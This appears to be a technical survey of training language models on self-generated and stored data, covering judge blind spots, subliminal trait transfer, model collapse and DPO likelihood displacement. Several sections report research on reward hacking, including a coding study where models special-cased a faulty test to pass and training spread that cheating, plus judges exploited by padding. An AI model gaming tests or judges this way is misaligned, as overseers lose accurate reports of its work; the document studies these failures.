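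$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\rho}$$

Human experts re-marked solutions that had passed the filter, grouping the problems by how many samples the student had needed to get a pass. The share of false passes rose with the number of samples, and judge models underestimated it. Sampling a hard prompt until enough responses pass evens out the mix of easy and hard prompts, but it therefore also adds the least reliable data. A random audit of the kept responses can miss this because most of them answer easy prompts, so the developer needs to re-mark responses to low-pass-rate prompts separately.

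Judging a response several times removes some errors when the verdicts vary, but it cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a setup in which one model writes solutions and gives several verdicts on each. Only solutions with a clear enough majority enter the training data. The verdicts were more accurate when the required majority was larger.

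### Errors the judge repeats

Many of a judge's mistakes are repeatable. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) defines a verifier's blind-spot rate as the share of the student's real errors that the verifier accepts. A training loop that uses a verifier with blind spots removes the errors the verifier can detect and keeps the others.

The table below shows how much this matters over several rounds. All three cases start from the same 5% of bad responses and assume that the student reproduces the kept data exactly after each round. In the first, the filter's errors are independent each time. In the second, the filter always accepts the same tenth of the bad responses and rejects the same tenth of the good ones. In the third, the judge gives that tenth of the bad responses its highest score, and the developer keeps the best of eight samples.

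| Round | Independent errors | Same errors every round | Flaw gets the top score, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.58% | 0.58% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.58% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.007% | 0.58% | 92% |

Independent errors soon disappear. A flaw that a yes/no filter always misses stays at a constant level after the first round, because everything the student then writes passes. Ranking $N$ samples makes the flaw spread, because a flawed response wins whenever at least one sample has the flaw. If a share $p$ of the student's responses (here 0.5%) have the flaw at the start, the share after $k$ rounds is $1-(1-p)^{N^k}$. This assumes that the student copies its training data exactly, which real students don't do, so the flaw should spread more slowly in practice.

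Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zhou trained Qwen3 models, with step-by-step reasoning suppressed, on the verdicts of a judge that had no reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at 0.20. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and neither stronger judges nor training against the whole panel solved the problem. Zhou found the same pattern without training when selecting the best of $N$ samples in code and competition mathematics. The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed one minus the accuracy, so it can be largest on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

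A judge's flaw spreads only if the student produces responses that exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore combines how often the judge accepts each kind of flawed response with how often the student writes it, both measured before training. In runs where nobody had planted flawed responses, the student produced them too rarely for exploitation to start within 300 steps. Both measurements take few resources, and a developer can use them to decide which loopholes to address first.

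A blind spot usually shows up as a judge score that keeps rising while an independent measure stays flat. Responses may also grow longer from round to round, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes as the most common form of exploitation. A second judge not used in training catches some of these faults. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), padding and repetition that had raised scores from the small training judge worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. But Zhou's panel shows that judges can share blind spots about correctness, so a better check is a set of problems with known answers that the judge never sees. This set should also be separate from the examples used to tune the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge prompt that agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

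Data from other models have the same problem whenever a judge selects or labels them, and DPO can also learn a shortcut such as length from stored pairs. But stored responses do not change in reaction to the judge, so the problem does not grow each round unless the developer starts sampling from the student.

### Subliminal learning

A filter can also work perfectly and still let an unwanted trait through. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data that have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A teacher model gets a system prompt such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The filter keeps only completions made up entirely of numbers and separators. The student trains on 10,000 of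 these, without the system prompt, and then answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

In one of these runs, the share of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The size of the effect varies widely between traits. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher with a preference for owls named the owl as their favourite in 9% of answers, while students of a teacher with a preference for crimson named crimson in 65%.

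Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when teacher and student had different starting weights, and offered a theoretical explanation. If a teacher is a slightly changed copy of the student, training on almost any of its outputs moves the student in a similar direction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, identified what the student learns. They measured the average change that the trait prompt $s_{\text{trait}}$, compared with a neutral prompt, makes to the model's internal activations $h$:

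$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\right]$$

Training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait transferred. The trait did transfer when they added the direction to a teacher that had no trait prompt. Different models represent the same concept by different directions, which would explain why training another model on the numbers transfers little of the trait.

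This matters for self-generated data because the teacher in most of these experiments is the student itself under a different prompt, so the data are off-policy but not off-model. Samples from the student under the prompt it will train with have no such shift to pass on, because the sampler and the student are the same. A risk appears when the developer samples under a special system prompt, or from a checkpoint with other training, and then trains the original model on the results. The filter can remove every visible trace of the prompt or the extra training and still leave the shift in the data.

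Transfer between different models happens, but it is usually much weaker. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) trained many students on number lists from biased teachers and counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
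|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest cross-model results for Pythia often came after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined. Still, using data from another model does not eliminate the risk. Tang, Anand and Paulo also tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies token probabilities. Preferences transferred there too, and transfer was not consistently stronger between models that shared a starting model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training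 Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found the same for harmful behaviour. A student became misaligned on harmless prompts even though it wrote all of the responses itself, and the effect was stronger than under SFT on the teacher's text. Inspecting the text cannot reveal the unwanted trait in that setup, because the trait comes from the teacher's token probabilities.

A filter can also transmit a trait just by selecting responses. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, reproduced an experiment that starts with ordinary preference pairs. Each pair is scored by how much a prompt about loving owls increases a teacher model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. Training a student with DPO on the 5% of pairs with the largest increase gave it a preference for owls, although the teacher had written none of the text. This selection was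 deliberate, but a judge with a strong preference unrelated to quality could have the same effect by accident.

It is unclear how much of this would occur in ordinary training. Nief and colleagues found that transfer disappeared when they updated all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Feng disputes this, finding that full fine-tuning also transferred the trait with a better learning rate and up to a million examples, though small LoRA adapters needed only about 10,000. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for one answer letter transferred in seven of eight models, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. According to *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices*, changing any one of many experimental details can remove the effect, and nobody can yet reliably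 predict which traits a training process will pass on.

Scrambling the data does not reliably remove the effect, although earlier experiments had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of it. Tang, Anand and Paulo counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's completions, then replaced every number in an unbiased model's completions with an independent draw from those frequencies. Training on the altered completions still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

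To detect such a trait, a developer can train a control student on the same model's answers to the same prompts, sampled without the special system prompt, and compare the two students on questions about the suspected trait. The result can depend on the test prompt. The Qwen student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when the test left out the default system prompt it had seen in training. It is also better to read token probabilities directly, because sampled answers can miss an early effect. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of the word "cat" rose steadily while the share of sampled answers naming cats stayed near zero for a thousand steps. All of these tests require some idea of which trait to look for.

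### Honest answers with traces of cheating

In subliminal learning, the data look unrelated to the trait. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, studied a related case in which a reader can see what is wrong with the data, but a filter on outcomes does not check for it. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was incorrect, so the model could pass every test only by cheating and writing a special case for the incorrect one. A system prompt encouraged this, and the model cheated in 28% of its responses.

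The experimenters drew ten responses to each problem, kept the honest solutions and discarded any problem without one. A judge model filtered the responses, and manual inspection caught two or three cheating solutions it had missed. The final dataset had 146 responses, each with the model's reasoning and an honest solution. The experimenters trained one copy of the model on these responses with the system prompt still in place, and another with the prompt removed.

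The copy trained with the prompt in place cheated less than before, but the copy trained without it cheated significantly more than the original model on new problems of the same kind. It cheated almost as often as a model trained normally on only cheating responses. A reader of the post objected that this comparison is uneven, because normal training kept the system prompt that asked for cheating.

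The proposed explanation is that SFT reinforces the reasoning as well as the answer. Half of the kept responses mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one response, the model considered adding a special case for the faulty test but then wrote the correct function. The model reasoned this way in response to an instruction in the prompt, but the student is trained without that prompt, so it learns to think about passing the tests even when nobody has asked it to.

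The filter formula for self-generated data shows where the procedure goes wrong. If $s$ is the prompt that invites cheating and $a(x,y)$ is 1 for honest solutions, the student trains towards

$$q(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x,s)\,a(x,y)$$

Ordinary filtering would use $\pi(y\mid x)$ in place of $\pi(y\mid x,s)$. The filter removes the responses that cheat, but the honest ones keep the relative proportions they had under $s$. Filtering is guaranteed to make the smallest possible change to the distribution that supplied the samples, which here is the model's distribution under a prompt that the student no longer sees.

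To separate subliminal transfer from the effect of the visible reasoning, the experimenters trained other OpenAI models on the same data. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with, cheated less. In every case, training without the prompt led to more cheating than training with it, so part of the effect carries over to other models and cannot be purely subliminal. Reasoning written by another model under an undesirable prompt can therefore do similar harm. In separate experiments at Anthropic, described in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that only discuss such cheating can raise or lower how often a model does it, which makes an effect from the visible reasoning more plausible.

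The evidence comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. They also did not train on the final code alone, which would show whether the reasoning is responsible. But developers commonly sample under one prompt and train under another to build the effect of a helpful instruction into the weights. The warning sign would be an increase in cheating after training on data in which reviewers find none. A developer can catch this by testing on new problems from the training task and by training a second student with the original prompt left in. A developer can also search the kept reasoning for talk of tests, graders or rewards to see how common it is, then have the filter reject responses that contain it.

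### Loss of variety over repeated rounds

Training on self-generated data can also remove rare good responses. If 1% of a student's acceptable answers take an unusual approach and the developer keeps 100 answers, there is a 37% chance that none of them takes that approach. If the next model reproduces the kept data exactly, the approach is then lost permanently. If each model copies $n$ samples from the one before, the expected chance that two responses differ is multiplied by $1-1/n$ each round. With 16 samples, that chance falls to about half its original value after ten rounds. Real students generalise between prompts, which slows the loss.

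This is the basic argument behind "model collapse", a term that became widely known in 2024 when Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of models on the previous one's output. Rare content disappeared first, and then quality declined. The early theory and experiments mostly studied unfiltered output with little or no original data. Those conditions are much harsher than the usual alignment training, which runs for a few rounds on filtered responses.

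Adding original data helps because it can bring back rare approaches. If human answers make up a tenth of every training set, and 1% of them take an unusual approach, that approach makes up at least 0.1% of the data in every round. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises later theoretical work in which stability depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data and how the sample size changes over time. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

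The case for filtering is weaker. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses linear regression with a verifier that selects synthetic examples. It proves that retraining can improve the model in the short term, depending on the verifier's bias, how selective it is and the number of samples. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* cites a 2026 result that biased selection speeds up collapse. This fits the code models mentioned earlier, which got worse despite filtering.

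Experiments on a single round are more encouraging. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) compared sets of 5,000 coding solutions for training Qwen3-4B. It measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts solves a problem. Training on solutions that had passed high-quality tests slightly lowered pass@1 but clearly raised pass@5 and pass@10. Training on randomly chosen solutions lowered pass@1 more and raised pass@10 only slightly.

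If pass@1 rises from round to round while pass@10 or pass@100 stays flat or falls, that is a warning sign that the model is losing diversity. In open-ended writing, responses to the same prompt begin to share openings, structure and examples. Average quality scores can miss this, because every response may still be good. A developer can track the number of distinct correct approaches per prompt, or the average similarity between samples, and compare both with the starting model.

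A fixed dataset from other models does not go through this cycle, because the student's output never becomes its own training data. The dataset can still be narrow if one model wrote most of it, and even narrower if that model's output had already lost variety.

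## What each method does to low-probability token sequences

Filtered SFT trains on responses the student has just written, so the data seldom includes text to which the student assigns very low probability. DPO on stored pairs trains on whatever the dataset contains, however unlikely the student is to write it. The loss is designed to lower the probability of the rejected response in each pair. Even when that response is already very unlikely, each update also changes the probabilities of text outside the pair, because the model's probabilities must sum to one and all its outputs depend on the same weights.

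### The DPO gradient

The DPO loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$, where $u=\beta[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model's probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the gradient of $u$, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

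Gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, so it raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with weight $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$. At the start of training, $u=0$ and $\sigma(-u)=0.5$. The weight shrinks as the chosen response's log-ratio rises above the rejected one's. In the earlier example, where the log-ratios differed by 30 nats and $\beta$ was 0.1, $\sigma(-3)$ is 0.047, about a tenth of the starting value of 0.5.

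The weight that direct preference optimization (DPO) gives a preference pair depends on how far the student has moved from the reference model, not on how likely either response is. A rejected response with a log-probability of −60 and one with −240 get the same weight at first, even though the student would never write the second. By contrast, reinforcement learning on the student's own samples can push a failed response down only after the student has produced it, so the average push is proportional to the response's probability and is effectively zero at a probability of $e^{-240}$.

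The shrinking weight should keep DPO from making large updates on pairs that the student already separates well. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, argues that the weight often shrinks too little. When the rejected response is an "easy negative", the loss is already small, but the gradient on that response can remain disproportionately large and noisy.

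### A four-token example

The model's raw token scores are its logits, $z_j$, which it converts into probabilities $\pi_j=e^{z_j}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The log-probability of token $v$ responds to a change in the logits as follows:

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_v}{\partial z_j}=\begin{cases}1-\pi_v & \text{if } j=v\\ -\pi_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A step of size 1 that lowers $\log\pi_v$ therefore reduces the token's own logit by $1-\pi_v$ and raises every other token's logit by that token's probability. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. Lowering the last token's log-probability changes the four logits by +0.60, +0.30, +0.09 and −0.99. The table shows the probabilities after this step and after three others.

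| Step | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Push token 4 down | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| Push token 1 down | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 |
| Push token 4 up | 0.498 | 0.336 | 0.124 | 0.041 |
| Push token 1 up | 0.740 | 0.184 | 0.068 | 0.008 |

Pushing down the unlikely token lowers its probability by less than one percentage point but raises the most likely token's by more than eight. Most of that gain comes from the two middle tokens, which the update did not target. Their probabilities fall because their logits rise less than the most likely token's. Pushing down the most likely token instead raises the probability of every other token.

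The student samples token 4 at this position only 1% of the time, so most updates in on-policy training target more likely tokens. A fixed dataset can include a rejected response from another model that contains token 4, in which case the student trains on that token in every pass over the data.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They proved for a simple classifier that lowering one output's probability always raises that of the most likely remaining output. They also described how likely outputs generally gain probability while unlikely ones lose it. The effect is stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few outputs, as pretrained language models do, and when training pushes down an output that is already unlikely. They proposed this as one reason DPO usually works less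 well on other models' responses than on the student's own.

The idea was tested on small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 stored preference pairs. The test tracked the log-probabilities of many possible responses to 500 of the prompts during training, including the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and answers to other questions. DPO eventually made all of these less likely.

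To find where the missing probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the student's most likely token at each position in a chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes over the data). This was faster than the rise for the chosen responses themselves during SFT, from −130 to −90. The most likely token at each position need not belong to a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why some models start repeating phrases after DPO. However, a typical DPO run makes only one or a few passes over its data, far fewer than eight.

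### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The falling probability of the chosen responses in these runs is the likelihood displacement described earlier. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures it by the average log-probability of the chosen responses over a whole dataset. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as a rewording of it, and catastrophic if much worse responses gain probability, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

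The DPO loss does not prevent either kind. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy that minimises the loss still minimises it if the probabilities of all the dataset's responses to a prompt are multiplied by a common factor. The remaining probability can go to any responses outside the dataset.

Razin and colleagues proved that squeezing cannot be the whole explanation. A DPO update also pushes the chosen response up. Suppose that in the four-token example token 3 is the chosen response and token 4 the rejected one. The upward push adds 0.91 to token 3's logit and subtracts each other token's probability from that token's logit. Adding the downward push on token 4 cancels the changes to tokens 1 and 2, so overall token 3's logit rises by 1 and token 4's falls by 1. The new probabilities are 0.522,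 0.261, 0.213 and 0.003. The chosen token's probability has more than doubled, and the most likely token's has fallen.

The proof covers a model that learns only its output layer and has a single pair of one-token responses. In that setting, where Ren and Sutherland also proved the squeezing effect, the chosen response can never become less likely. In longer responses, the two pushes cancel only where the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text. After the responses diverge, the pushes act at different positions, so squeezing can still occur along the rejected response. But a fall in the chosen response's probability then needs another cause, which Razin and colleagues attribute to the model's internal representations.

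#### Similar responses

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. It also stores a list of the same length for each token $v$, the unembedding $W_v$. The token's logit is the inner product of $h$ and $W_v$. When DPO trains on a preferred one-token answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. This raises the logit of any token whose unembedding has a positive inner product with that direction.

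Suppose the chosen answer is "No", the rejected one is "Never", and the unembeddings have only two numbers each. The difference between the two is then $(0.5,-0.5)$, and a step of size 1 in that direction has these effects:

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.5 |
| No (chosen) | (−1, 0) | −0.5 |
| Never (rejected) | (−1.5, 0.5) | −1.0 |

"No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. The two negative answers have so much in common that the difference between them points partly towards "Yes". A real update also changes the unembeddings, which directly raises the logit of "No", so "No", the chosen answer, loses probability only if the effect through $h$ is larger.

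Razin and colleagues observed this in real models by training each one with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. With "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The chosen answer's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting they tested. Earlier papers had attributed the drop to limited model capacity, training with many examples at once or the SFT stage before DPO. But it occurred here with a single prompt, including in an 8-billion-parameter model and in models that had skipped SFT, so none of these is necessary.

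For longer responses, they derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{w,k},\ \sum_{k'} h_{l,k'}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k} h_{w,k}\Big\|^2$$

Here $h_{w,k}$ is the hidden embedding just before the $k$th token of the chosen response, and $h_{l,k'}$ is the same for the rejected one. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from different points in the ranking. The higher the scores in a group, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall, so a developer cannot find the risky pairs just by comparing the texts.

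*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes similar pairs as still the main explanation for displacement in the literature. It also links displacement to the drops in mathematics and reasoning performance that several groups have seen after DPO. Few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so probability that leaves the chosen solution is likely to go to a wrong one.

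#### Semantic spillover

Updates from different preference pairs can also interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues analysed a DPO step without this interference. They found that a response becomes more likely if it wins more of its comparisons in the data than the student's current probabilities imply, and that a response that never appears in the data gets no update. Most responses in a preference dataset appear in only one pair. A chosen response that appears only once wins its only comparison, so under this analysis it should always become more likely.

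Training on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Most unrelated responses hardly changed, but one with a meaning similar to the chosen response also became noticeably more likely. A single step on a full batch of pairs made many chosen responses less likely. The paper attributes part of this drop to spillover, in which training on one response also changes the likelihood of others with related meanings. Training against a rejected response to one prompt can therefore make a chosen response to another prompt less likely.

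Spillover can also be useful. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, rephrasings of the rejected responses lost probability faster than rephrasings of the chosen ones, although neither were in the training data. Without this generalisation, a developer would have to lower the probability of every wording of a bad answer separately.

### Training on the student's own pairs can still cause displacement

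The refusal experiment of Razin and colleagues is strong evidence that sampling both responses from the student does not prevent displacement, and therefore that unlikely rejected responses are not its only cause. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had each write two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

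Gemma and Llama were trained entirely on on-policy pairs to make them refuse more often, but both refused less often. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

This happened because the pairs were too similar. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much as it had lowered the probability of "Never" in favour of "No". Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals.

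Razin and colleagues also trained on human-labelled pairs from a varied set of other models. The chosen responses then became more likely and the refusal rate did not fall. Off-model data were safer in this experiment than the student's own samples, although the two datasets differed in their labels as well as in which models wrote the responses. A student that nearly always behaves the same way will often write two similar responses, so on-policy sampling can make this problem more common. For mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues skipped prompts whose samples all passed or all failed, a rule that would have excluded these pairs.

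The problem extends to reinforcement learning. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) applies the same analysis to GRPO, which trains on the student's current samples, and describes a "lazy" form of displacement in which correct responses gain little probability or lose some. A failed solution often shares many correct steps with a successful one, so lowering its probability also penalises those steps. Ren's remedy, which identifies the tokens in failed responses that training should not penalise, improved average mathematics scores for several Qwen2.5 models.

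### The 3D-properties

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe three related problems with DPO. The probability of the rejected response drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing rejected responses, and the freed probability disperses to responses outside the dataset. Their argument starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the two sequence probabilities, here $\pi^+$ for the chosen response and $\pi^-$ for the rejected one:

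$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}/\partial\pi^-}{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}/\partial\pi^+}=-\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

As the rejected response becomes less likely, this ratio grows without limit. If $\beta$ is below 1, the gradient for the rejected response goes to infinity and the one for the chosen response goes to zero.

This ratio overstates the imbalance because training adjusts logits rather than adjusting sequence probabilities directly. The chain rule multiplies each gradient by the corresponding probability, which cancels the ratio. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the gradients on individual tokens are similar in size for both responses. They maintain that the imbalance still matters over whole sequences, so their case depends mainly on the experiments.

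The first experiment used a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The probability of the chosen responses rose at first and then fell, while that of the unseen responses increased. The problem was mildest when both responses in a pair started with a high probability, as the student's own samples would. The second experiment trained Baichuan2-33B, a 33-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics pairs from different sources. For the student's own responses, GPT-4 picked the best of eight samples per problem as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. The other chosen responses were the dataset's written solutions, and the other rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B. The table gives the average log-probability per token before and after training, and the share of answers on two mathematics tests to which GPT-4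 gave full marks. The model scored 44.5% before this training.

| Chosen written by | Rejected written by | Chosen, before and after | Rejected, before and after | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | −0.360, −0.363 | −0.363, −0.367 | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Student | −1.431, −1.273 | −0.353, −0.425 | 44.2% |
| Student | Qwen | −0.346, −0.344 | −1.120, −1.433 | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen | −1.284, −1.227 | −1.145, −1.223 | 46.6% |

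Yan and colleagues emphasise that the log-probability of the rejected responses fell least in the first row, which also has the best score. In the third row, where the student wrote only the chosen response, it fell by 0.31 nats per token, or about 63 nats over 200 tokens. But the size of the fall does not explain the other scores, because it was nearly the same in the second and fourth rows, and only the fourth run improved on the untrained model.

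The chosen responses became less likely (likelihood displacement) only in the first row, by 0.003 nats per token. That run scored best, so a small fall may not be a sign of harm. The two runs with mixed authorship did worst. This may be because the student could tell the responses in each pair apart by style alone, since one was far more likely than the other before training.

### How SFT treats unlikely text

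SFT has no such downward push, but it also responds most strongly to unlikely tokens. A step that raises a token's log-probability increases its logit by $1-\pi_v$, which is 0.99 for the least likely token in the four-token example and 0.40 for the most likely. One step on token 4 makes it four times as likely and lowers token 1's probability by ten percentage points. SFT on another author's text therefore changes the student most at the tokens to which it assigns the lowest probability. Some of those tokens carry the content the developer wants to teach, but others only reflect the author's style, so some developers mask the least likely tokens.

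Ren and Sutherland found spillover in SFT too. As training went on, the model became more likely to answer a prompt with the chosen responses to other training prompts, although their probability rose more slowly than the right answer's. They suggest this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases it learned from another.

The student's own samples contain few very unlikely tokens. Without a filter, the large updates from rarely sampled tokens and the small updates from frequently sampled ones cancel out on average. With a filter, the expected update comes entirely from the difference between what the student writes and what passes. This protects the student from large, unnecessary changes, but it gives the developer little control over behaviour that is already rare.

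Suppose the student gives some kind of harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 samples. The chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 samples is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 9.5\%$$

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 samples, and a developer draws 1,000 samples for training. There is a 90.5% chance that the harmful answer never appears, in which case a perfect filter removes nothing and the model trains on the same data as it would have without the filter. The developer would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once, and even estimating such a low rate takes special methods. If the answer does appear, the filter discards it, so SFT never pushes its probability down directly. Even with unlimited samples, the filtered distribution would differ from the model's own by only 0.0001 nats. DPO and reinforcement learning on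 the same samples can train against the harmful answer, but only if it appears.

Filtered training can therefore reduce a rare bad behaviour only through generalisation from common ones. A student that learns to refuse ordinary harmful requests more firmly may also become less likely to comply with unusual ones, but the filter does not guarantee this.

With stored pairs, the developer can target the behaviour directly by writing or collecting an example of the harmful answer, pairing it with a good one and training on the pair as often as needed. DPO gives that pair full weight from the first step, even if the student would produce the harmful answer only once in a million samples. In the four-token example, one step cut the probability of token 4 by a factor of more than four.

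Squeezing moves probability mainly to continuations that were already likely for the student. If the most likely one is a good refusal, pushing down an unlikely harmful answer could make that refusal even more likely. Squeezing is riskier when the student's most likely continuation is bad, or when the rejected response closely resembles the good ones.

### Remedies

Several remedies change the loss so that the student can no longer satisfy it equally well by lowering both responses. The simplest adds an SFT term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which rewards the student for keeping the chosen response likely. DPO-Positive, which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only if the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

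$$u=\beta\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)-\lambda\max(0,-\rho(y_w))\big]$$

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1, so that lowering that response's probability reduces the student's loss by less.

Both students from the earlier DPO example widen the margin between the chosen and rejected responses by 30 nats, but one makes the chosen response more likely and the other makes it less likely. The table gives their losses for $\beta=0.1$.

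| Loss | Chosen +10, rejected −20 | Chosen −10, rejected −40 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| DPO with SFT term, $\lambda=0.01$ | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=5$ | 0.05 | 2.13 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The evidence for the SFT term is fairly good. Razin and colleagues proved that it always adds an upward push on the chosen response's probability, and in their refusal experiment it prevented the drop in refusals. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the probability of chosen responses hardly fell in DPO runs with such a term, but there was no run without the term, so the probability might not have fallen without it either. If another model wrote the chosen responses, the term also brings back SFT's large gradients on unlikely tokens. Razin and colleagues' analysis also supports DPO-Positive, which adds an upward push by giving the chosen response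 more weight than the rejected one, but their refusal experiment did not include DPO-Positive.

Yang and colleagues compared a DPO-Shift step with a DPO step. The difference in how much the two steps change the chosen response's log-probability is proportional to $1-f$ and to the overlap between the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses. The overlap was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, so DPO-Shift usually makes the chosen response more probable than DPO does. This is consistent with the dataset, which includes pairs with nearly identical responses, including one in which both are "Female." But DPO-Shift also reduced the margin between the responses for 81.7% of pairs, so Yang and colleagues recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. With suitable values of $f$, Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B did better than with DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and in direct comparisons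 of their answers.

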